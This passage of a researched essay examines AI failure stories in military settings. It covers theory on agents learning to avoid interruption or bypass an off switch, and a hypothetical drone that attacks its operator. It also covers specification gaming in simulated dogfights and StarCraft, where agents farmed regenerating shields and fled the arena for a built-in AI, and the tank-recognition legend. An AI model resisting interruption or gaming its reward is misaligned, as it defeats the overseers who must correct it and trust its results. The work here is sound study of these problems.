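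Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate how much reward will follow each action. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available at the next step, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, whereas Sarsa can learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. In the small world they use for the proof, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when interruptions are frequent. Sarsa then takes a route worth 1.8 on which nobody can interrupt it. Sarsa does not learn to avoid interruption if it leaves forced actions out of its estimates.

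A drone that learned this way would treat all ten targets in the invented mission as available. It would assign a value of 100 to obedience and 90 to killing the operator, so it would not attack the operator. It would also never learn which targets the operator tends to refuse, so it would keep proposing them.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a world with finitely many situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action forever. A drone that crashes can try again only in a simulator. The agent must also ignore some interruptions during training, though a shrinking share of them, and no air force would accept that in live flight. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, so great ability does not by itself make an agent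 resist interruption. They leave open whether the result holds for methods that adjust a policy directly by making rewarded actions more frequent, and a drone might well be trained that way.

### Giving the machine a reason to wait

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design in which the machine benefits from having an off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

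Suppose a drone estimates an 80% chance that a strike is worth 10 to its own side and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, because the building may be a school. Striking at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for an operator who always decides correctly is worth 8, because the operator stops the strike only when the building is a school. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

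The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the operator decides correctly only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2 and the drone does better to strike at once. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if the operator is right more than two-thirds of the time. A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing from waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always bad. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

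The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to Hamilton's drone. The drone's score already fixes the exact value of a kill, so a veto gives it no new information and only stops it from scoring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cover this case, showing that if a robot treats the human as a part of its environment that switches it off at random, waiting for the human's decision is never better than the best of its other options. In the invented mission, where a kill scores 10 points, a target that the operator will approve with 60% probability is worth an average of 6 points to a drone that waits and 10 to one that doesn't.

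*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance between too little doubt, which gives a robot less reason to defer, and too much, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. The original model also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

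### Did specialists find the story plausible?

Specialists who commented in 2023 disagreed about how seriously to take the mechanism, though few believed that the test had happened. Wood (2023), an ethicist of war at Ghent University, took the mechanism seriously. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* argues that dangerous and unexpected behaviour of this sort is real and that militaries test weapons to find it. Wood wrote that a drone that fired on its operator in testing would certainly fail the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons. He also thought designers should keep the imaginary drone's useful ability to find new ways to complete its mission, while ruling out friendly targets.

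Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she was glad people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios, and called this one an example of the alignment problem. Scharre doubted that learning agents often turn on their controllers, but still called it a good thought experiment because systems sometimes do surprising things. Shanahan, the most dismissive of the four, thought it was a stretch to believe that any of it was more than fiction "right now". Wood traced the attack to a score that rewarded kills, but none of the four discussed what the simulator would have to contain or how much practice the drone would need to learn to attack its operator.

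The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that all the defence and AI experts its reporter spoke to were very sceptical of Hamilton's claims. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, said that designers of aircraft control systems always include a second computer, programmed in the old way, that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. This is similar to the lock in the invented mission, which only has to check whether an approval has arrived. The second computer's task is harder because a drone flying towards a friendly radio tower may look normal until it fires.

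## Have learning agents gamed the scoring in simulated combat?

Learning agents have gamed the scoring in simulated combat, but the clearest cases come from a video game, and there is less evidence from military simulators. The most famous contest between combat agents, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, produced an odd way of winning that some people consider a loophole and others consider good tactics.

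### Head-on at AlphaDogfight

Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University hosted. On the last day an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

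The simulated jets had no guns. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that stretched out from its own nose. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the cone was 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, and it spared the teams from having to teach their agents when to pull a trigger. The Lockheed team gives the exact rule. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, write that the opponent had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away, in a cone two degrees across (one degree either side of the nose). At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

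$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500},$$

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0 at 3,000. A jet lost when damage used up its health or when it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where the opponent cannot shoot back. Heron's agent instead turned at once and flew straight at its opponent. It veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Against the other teams' agents, it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times.

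The damage formula helps explain why this worked. Two jets that fly at each other at about 425 miles per hour each close at about 1,250 feet per second, so they cross the scoring zone in two seconds. An agent that holds its aim for those two seconds does as much damage as it would in one second at 500 feet behind its opponent's tail, without first having to win a turning fight to get there. The opponent can also score during the pass, so the agent with the steadier aim wins. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that his agent won many of its fights with Lockheed's in these passes, in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped.

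Steady aim was easier in the simulator than it would be in the air because the simulator gave each agent the exact position and motion of both jets, with no sensor noise.

### Loophole or good tactics?

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, suggested in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and mentioned peculiar behaviour in the fights. In real training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from angles greater than 135 degrees, which prevents head-on shots. The simulator left out both rules, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both sides broke them routinely. Banger said the rules give human pilots habits that the AI could exploit.

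The 500-foot rule prevents accidents, but the Center for Public Integrity gives a reason for it that would also matter in a war. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine. Pope and colleagues mention only gun damage and flying too low as ways to lose health, so a collision or a cloud of debris apparently cost an agent nothing. This is the best reason to call the tactic a loophole. (The near misses themselves earned no points, because the scoring zone began at 500 feet. They were just a cheap way to end an attack that had already scored.)

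However, no air force would apply its training limits in combat, and Banger said that against a single real enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". Lockheed's agent independently learned similar attacks. It switched between three policies, two of which were rewarded for pointing at the opponent regardless of the direction of approach. Those two learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The complete agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0. These results suggest that the contest itself favoured head-on attacks, and that Heron's agent didn't learn them just because of a quirk in its training. They don't settle whether the attacks were good tactics, because a flaw in the shared simulator would have led both agents to exploit it.

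Whether this was specification gaming depends on the purpose of the contest. DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight, and DeMay and colleagues conclude that it could, though they concede that perfect information was unrealistic. The head-on attacks did not defeat that purpose, but if they relied on unpenalized near-collisions and perfect aim, they would have defeated a search for tactics to use in a real jet. AlphaDogfight is therefore better evidence of an incomplete simulator than of gaming. A rerun with noisy sensors and fatal collisions could show how well the tactic works under those conditions.

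### Two tricks in StarCraft

The StarCraft cases are less ambiguous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their developers had not expected. Two come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side.

The first case is plainly specification gaming. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields, but one of the game's armies, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalled that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it straight away earns 150 points, but stripping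 its shield ten times earns 500 and leaves it alive.

In the second case, the agents received no reward for damage along the way. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalled that the rewards kept rising, so the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which is fairly competent, then took over the units and fought for them. The team changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take control of the units.

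Here the agents could learn nothing about fighting even if the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted. Training looked successful on the reward curve, and people noticed the problem only when they watched the agents. Aircraft can have a similar handover of control. If a drone's simulator includes a competent backup computer, like the one Steve Wright described to the BBC, that takes over whenever the drone behaves strangely, a policy could learn to behave strangely to trigger it. The policy would then score well in training without learning to fly the mission.

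Both accounts are recollections, and neither includes the number of training runs or how often the tricks appeared. But there is little reason to doubt them, because both come from people describing flaws in experiments they worked on.

A third case in the same collection resembles missile evasion. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained an agent to survive inside the imitation. In early experiments the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever firing, and that also put out fireballs as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy does well in the imitation but fails in the real game. An aircraft trained to dodge missiles in a faulty simulator could likewise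 learn maneuvers that fail against real missiles, and its own side would discover this only in combat.

### Did Eurisko find the loopholes?

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, is a much older case. It used rules of thumb that it could revise, not a neural network. In June 1981, its task was to explore fleet designs for Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a tabletop war game with several hundred rules, according to a paper abstract reproduced in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. Metz describes the tournament that followed in San Mateo, California, in *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*. Several hundred people attended, and each player spent an imaginary trillion-dollar budget on a fleet of warships. Winning fleets advanced to the next round.

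Eurisko designed fleets and compared them in simulated battles. Nick's *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes Eric Drexler's account in *Engines of Creation*, in which the other contestants laughed at the strange-looking fleet and then lost to it. The fleet won every round, and the sponsors changed the rules in 1982.

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of rule changes written after the first year of tournaments, supports part of this. The file survives in a Stanford directory labelled with Lenat's initials. Housman reports that the winners in 1981 were "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles rather than the wedge-shaped star destroyers many had expected. Missiles weighed nothing and launchers never ran out of them. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and some games ran for more than 400 turns without a result. The draft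 limits the missiles and gives every ship some chance of being hit.

*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by collins355, lists a fleet consistent with this. Of its 96 ships, 75 were armoured missile ships with hulls made from planetoids (small rocky bodies).

People had evidently found loopholes too, since Housman attributes several tricks to players in general and never mentions Eurisko. For example, many players tried to get around a limit on pilots by using robots. Designers also bought a single battery with many weapons, which they did not intend to fight with, because the rules let such a battery lose strength in steps instead of all at once. According to *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the winning design and Eurisko 40%.

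Housman's draft therefore confirms that the rules had holes and that somebody wanted to close them, but not that a machine found them by itself. Whether the fleet gamed anything is also debatable, because the object of the game was to win within the rules, and the fleet did. The organisers also needed battles to finish within the weekend, but that was not part of the object of the game.

### How designers try to prevent it

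People who train air-combat agents know about these problems. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards for intermediate steps often encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They relied on a series of gradually harder tasks for their own agents. Lockheed's team did add intermediate rewards, but had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of the fights, and kept adjusting the rewards in response. The team penalised its agent for flying too low. One of its policies also lost points for getting too close to an opponent from behind, where the danger was overshooting, but not for getting too close in a head-on pass.

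Other designers penalise collisions from any direction. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) assigns the lowest possible reward, −1, whenever two aircraft come within 10 metres of each other. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), a crash costs 200 points and a kill earns 200. An agent that shoots down an opponent and then crashes therefore nets zero from these two rules, so they give it no reason to trade its own aircraft for an enemy's.

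Designers also need to stop agents from exploiting the simulation's boundaries, as the StarCraft agents showed. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, where the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away forever behind it. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and adding a penalty for leaving it. The rules in *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) keep the jet inside the simulated area to prevent "unintended behavior" outside it, and *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) includes a boundary penalty in its reward.

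*BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for missile combat, can penalise duplicate launches and show how much each part of the reward contributes to the total. Such a breakdown could have exposed the shield trick in StarCraft, because the points for damage would have kept rising while the points for winning did not.

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that received 800 points for hitting the opponent with a missile and none for bringing it down by ramming. The agents learned to do both. Li and colleagues wanted missile kills and counted only those as successes. Two of the training methods tested for comparison almost never produced a correct launch, but their agents sometimes destroyed the opponent by flying into it.

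Ramming earned no points, but the rest of the reward probably explains it. At every step, an agent lost points in proportion to its distance from the opponent and to the angle between its direction of flight and the opponent. An agent that never learned to use its missile could still reduce both losses by flying straight at the opponent, which would lead to a collision if it kept going. Shooting down the opponent ended the episode. If ramming did too, it also stopped the deductions.

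This is one of the closest things to gaming in published work on learned air combat, but it is mild. The reward ranked a missile hit far above a collision, and the methods that failed to learn to shoot scored badly. One of them averaged about −1,033 points against an opponent flying in a straight line, while Li and colleagues' method averaged 72. Better training mostly solved the problem without changing the reward.

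Unplanned behaviour can also be what the designers want. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated drone earned more reward by getting better at its task, which was to catch another drone in a net. It turned so that as much of the net as possible faced its target, although the reward did not require this, and it learned to use both sides of the net.

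Recent papers on air combat tend to describe a safeguard without saying whether a failure prompted it. The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that agents rarely find loopholes. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. For example, a team that catches an agent circling outside the arena can quickly fix the boundary and publish only the version that worked.

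### From the simulator to a weapon

Whether a trick would work in a real weapon depends on where the loophole was. If it was a bug in the simulator, the trick stops working in the real world. A drone that had learned the StarCraft agents' second trick would leave the battle, but no built-in AI would take it over outside a real combat zone. Its operators would correctly conclude that it could not fight, even though its training scores had been excellent.

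A loophole in the score can still work outside the simulator if the real world offers the same opportunity. For example, an air force might train drones with a reward for damage to enemy airfields. A runway is easy to hit, and repair crews fill the craters overnight, so a drone could earn points from the same runway every day and ignore the bombers parked next to it. This trick wouldn't depend on unrealistic physics, as a regenerating shield in a video game does. It would also be harder to notice than a crash, because every mission report would show a successful strike.

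Even skills that an agent learns without gaming the scoring may not transfer well. When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences sometimes built up enough to change who won the fight. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real air and sensors vary by much more than one part in a million, and this variation could disrupt tricks that exploit the scoring as easily as it disrupts legitimate skills.

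The AlphaDogfight simulator also didn't require its agents to identify targets, which many weapons must do. The only other aircraft was the opponent, and the simulator gave the agent its exact position. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, was unimpressed by Heron's win for this reason. In a post that The Next Web reproduced, she asked people to call her when the AI in the plane could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants.

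## Did a neural network ever mistake the weather for tanks?

A neural network probably never mistook the weather for tanks. For more than thirty years, writers on machine learning have told a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks, but it only learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has found a report of the experiment or the name of anyone who worked on it. People still use the story to explain how a target recogniser can go wrong, so it matters where the story came from and which failure it describes.

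### The story and its variants

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI research, published the standard version of the story in 1992 with his brother Stuart. In their account, set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, the army photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. A network learned to tell the two sets apart, and it also correctly sorted pictures that the researchers had kept back from training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

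The Dreyfuses used the story to argue that a network will generalise as people do only if it closely resembles a human brain, including in its "socialization". They called the story a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year but left out the words "the legend of", as Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the story. The table compares the Dreyfuses' version with five others: one Fraser (1998) published online, one from a 2002 lecture at Rice University, one from Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook (2007), one the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told on video in 2011, and one from Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012).

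| Version | Who and when | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | The army, early days of the perceptron | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks on a sunny day) | More pictures of the same woods |
| Fraser | The Pentagon, 1980s | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks on a cloudy day) | A new set of photographs |
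| Rice lecture | The US military, Desert Storm | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glossy pictures versus blurry spy photographs | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| Rugg | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona versus grey steppe | A failed demonstration for the military |
| Minsky | A US research institution | Forest with and without tanks | A difference in how two rolls of film were developed | Someone noticed within hours |
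| Whitby | A research team | A firing range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

The story's details vary from one version to another. In Alexander Harrowell's version, the network searches reconnaissance photographs, including satellite pictures. In Katherine Hayles's, it has to tell real tanks from plywood ones. Fraser says there were 200 photographs in total, while other versions imply thousands. Chris Brew remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

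The missing source is stronger evidence against the story than the disagreements between versions, since people can garble a true story too. Branwen found that writers who cite anyone for the story cite someone recent, often Dreyfus, and that the citations go back no further. Kaufman adds that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened. He rejected one candidate, a set of Army images collected at Fort Carson in 1993, because the Dreyfuses had already published the story by then. He had also assumed that the events could only have happened in the 1980s, but corrected himself after a reader pointed him to a paper from 1964.

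### How a question may have become a fact

In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer responded to a small patch of the picture, and two further layers combined the results into a decision. The engineers calculated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them by repeated trial and correction. Kanal and N. C. Randall described the work in a 1964 paper. In 1991, Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding the work classified the final reports, so his team could not publish the results. The money promised for further work then went to a group using a different technology.

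The other piece of evidence comes from Edward Fredkin, who ran a computer-vision company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story, Fredkin said that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not say in the email that anyone had checked.

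Branwen reconstructs the story's history as follows. The talk was about Kanal and Randall's network, and nobody in the room could answer Fredkin's question on the spot. Listeners thought it was a good criticism and repeated it, and later described it as something the researchers had found. The Army had classified the reports and the team had moved on, so nobody contradicted them. Each teller had to invent an explanation of how the researchers discovered their mistake. Eventually a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, who published it in a book and an article.

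Another story changed in a similar way within about a year. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would spot the flaw. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as the story of a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

### Could Philco's network have learned brightness?

Fredkin's suggestion probably does not fit Philco's network, because its designers processed each picture to bring out edges before the network classified it. They used an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at a point, a common version computes

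$$L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4I(x,y).$$

Suppose a point of brightness 100 lies beside a dark tank, with three neighbours at 100 and one at 60. The Laplacian adds the four neighbours and subtracts four times the point, which gives 360 − 400, or −40. If the whole picture is 50 units brighter, the calculation is 560 − 600, which is also −40. In the middle of an evenly lit field, the result is 0 at either brightness. A network that receives only these numbers cannot learn how much light there was overall. According to a 1962 report on the project, the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

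The Laplacian does not eliminate shadows, though, because a shadow has edges like any other dark shape. Strong sunlight can also increase contrast, which makes the result larger at every edge. The Laplacian is therefore a better answer to Fredkin's version of the criticism than to the Dreyfuses' version, in which the network learned shadows. Branwen's second reason for doubt would apply to shadows too: Kanal and Randall's photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting. But Branwen was judging from old pictures and found parts of the 1964 description hard to follow.

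It is also uncertain whether Fredkin heard about Philco's network. He remembered a "random net", which fits a perceptron with randomly wired connections better than a network whose weights engineers had calculated. Branwen argues that if another Army project were the source, it would probably have left reports that are public by now, and reports of other projects have come to light. O'Connor (2022) used declassified documents to describe a secret effort from 1963 to 1966 to make the Mark I Perceptron useful to the people who interpreted US spy photographs. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, also discusses the CIA's tests of that machine for target recognition.

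The declassified report *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes a program that learned to separate tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. It did much better than chance on new pictures, getting 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right. The engineers suspected that "over-training" had caused some of the errors, because they had trained the program until it made no mistakes, even on very poor examples. They did not blame the weather for the errors.

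Kanal and Randall worked on finding tanks, and there is no good reason to doubt that Fredkin asked his question, although he described it half a century later. Branwen inferred the connection between their work and his question, as well as the path from Fredkin to Dreyfus. This account is a good guess, and much more likely to be true than the story itself. Philco's classified reports could show whether its network really worked as well as Kanal remembered.

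### Which failure does the story describe?

The network in the Dreyfuses' version took a shortcut because its training data were biased. Every tank was photographed in sunshine, so sunshine predicted tanks perfectly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates the same problem on a small scale with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The network did very well on pictures like those in training, but it relied on the shape's position and made mistakes on test pictures that broke this pattern. As with the launchers and the generator trucks, shape and position both gave the right answer throughout training.

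Some people who tell the story confuse learning the weather with overfitting, as Branwen points out. An overfitted network has, in effect, memorised its training pictures, so it fails even on new pictures from the same afternoon. A network that has learned the weather still does well on pictures kept back from training, because they show the same weather as the rest. In some versions of the story, the network fails on those pictures, yet the teller still attributes the failure to the weather.

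The two problems need different remedies. If the army took ten thousand more photographs on the same two days, it would be much harder for the network to memorise them all, but it could still use the weather to get every answer right. A few dozen pictures of tanks on a cloudy day would help more.

No version of the story is specification gaming in the sense of exploiting a score. In the Dreyfuses' version, every picture labelled as having a tank did have one, so the specification was correct, but the set of pictures was too narrow. The network could no longer find tanks in the new photographs, which makes this a capability failure, even if it could have sorted the photographs by weather without a mistake.

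### Does it matter whether the story is true?

Fraser ended his version by admitting that the story might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter", because he thought it perfectly illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks. He has a point, since a network can learn to recognize the weather instead of the tanks even if the Army never built one that did. Students who remember the story may also choose their training photographs more carefully.

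In *Picasso*, Henderson and Rothe (2017) concede that the story might not be true, but use it to introduce software that helps people see what a classifier relies on. One of its tools covers a picture one part at a time. When they covered parts of the treads in a photo of a tank, a standard image network gave a much lower probability that the photo showed a tank. Covering the sky made little difference. A test on one picture is very limited, but this kind of test is well suited to detecting the mistake in the story.

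Branwen thinks people should stop telling it. A myth cannot show how common biased data are or how much harm they do, and people who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. The story also exaggerates the usual damage. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained a simple classifier to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tried it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, which is a serious loss but far from total failure. (In a weapon, partial failure might be worse, since an army would be more likely to keep using a recogniser that often works.)

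Branwen also objects that the story encourages complacency. It makes neural networks look like toys that fail in obvious and slightly funny ways, so that anyone who compares the photographs can find the fault. Modern networks are widely used and can fail in ways that are much harder to see.

True stories could replace the tank story. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. According to Branwen, the programme failed partly because the dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, perhaps by the smell of the fuel. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a similar mistake in his own work. His project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of what it relied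 on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". Knowing the tank story had not prevented his mistake, though it may have helped him see at once what had gone wrong.

Branwen worries most that the story draws attention away from wrongly specified objectives. No amount of data will fix a reward for the wrong thing, although better data can fix a shortcut. Branwen also expects biased data to be a self-limiting problem, because a system in use produces new examples whenever it makes a mistake. That argument is much less convincing for weapons, because a drone that dives on the wrong vehicle destroys its own camera, and its operators may never learn what it hit.

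Repetition has also made the legend look more like a real event. The AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* describes it as "potentially apocryphal" but still lists it as Incident 29. The database's page on the *United States Government* names the government as the developer and user of the network, and *Report 422* files Branwen's debunking as a report of the incident. The database dates the event to 20 September 2011, without marking the date as an estimate. According to Branwen, that is the day a commenter named Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal". An automatic classifier has put the entry in a category for AI that pursues its own goals, although the story describes a different kind of failure.

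Hamilton defended his 2023 drone story much as Fraser defended the tank story, by pointing to the real problem behind it. Branwen's largest worry does not apply to the drone story, which is about a wrongly specified objective, but the complaint about complacency does. Anyone would notice a drone that killed its operator, but the drone that kept bombing one repaired runway would look like a success.

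Both stories can explain an incentive or a shortcut without being true, so a teacher can say that the story was made up without weakening the lesson much. It is a problem when the teller leaves that out, as Hubert Dreyfus did in his book and Hamilton did in his talk.

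## Do real target-recognition networks rely on the background?

Real target-recognition networks do rely on the background, at least in the public radar benchmarks (standard sets of images for comparing methods) where researchers have checked. The network in the tank story probably never existed, but specialists have known since 2004 that some networks identify military vehicles partly by the grass around them. The careful measurements all come from benchmarks, not fielded weapons. Accounts of military trials are few and omit most of the details.

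### Ten vehicles on grass

A synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along its path to make an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. The image shows how strongly each patch of ground reflects the pulses. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. Specialists call the speckled ground around it clutter.

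This kind of radar works at night and through cloud, so a network trained on its images cannot learn to detect sunlight. But Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell one target from another in these images. Edward Fredkin could see that the tank photographs differed in brightness, but few people would notice a similar flaw in a set of radar images.

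The best-known set of radar images is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then names the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

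The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from the same location, so the background should not reveal the type of vehicle unless each vehicle stayed on its own patch of grass while the radar flew around it. In that case, a network could learn to recognize the patch instead of the vehicle. Nobody outside the project can check whether each vehicle stayed in place, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

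### Blanking out the vehicle

One way to test for this shortcut is to black out the vehicle and see whether a network can still identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, and averaged the results of three training runs. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 MSTAR image, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on only these frames. It identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the central 64 by 64 pixels scored 98.5%, and one given the whole image scored 99.1%.

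Some of what looks like background may really come from the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues warn that radar echoes can bounce between a vehicle and the ground and show up outside the vehicle's outline, where they carry genuine information about its shape. Such echoes should be strongest close to the vehicle, though, and the network did hardly any better (74.9%) when Shaya blacked out a smaller square and left more of the nearby ground visible. The useful information therefore seems to be spread throughout the clutter. (The tip of a long shadow might still reach the frame.)

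Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It shows 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Despite this variety, when Shaya blacked out an 80-pixel square around each vehicle, a network still named 63.3% of them correctly, about 25 times the 2.5% expected from guessing. The vehicles are not always in the centre of the image, so the position of the square could have helped the network identify them. Shaya tested this with a network that saw only the square's position, and it scored 5.2%.

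The way the benchmark divides its images probably explains much of this result. The radar recorded the vehicles in four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received. The standard test divides the images at random between training and testing, so many test images must have a near-copy in the training set that shows the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. A network could do well by memorising these patches, without learning a general association such as that between buses and gravel.

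Shaya's test shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. Shaya trained a new network for each kind of input, so the test doesn't show how much a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is also in the image.

### What a network uses when it sees the whole image

Belloni and colleagues trained one network on whole MSTAR images, then tested it with parts of the images hidden. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they hid the vehicle, and to 33% when they hid the clutter.

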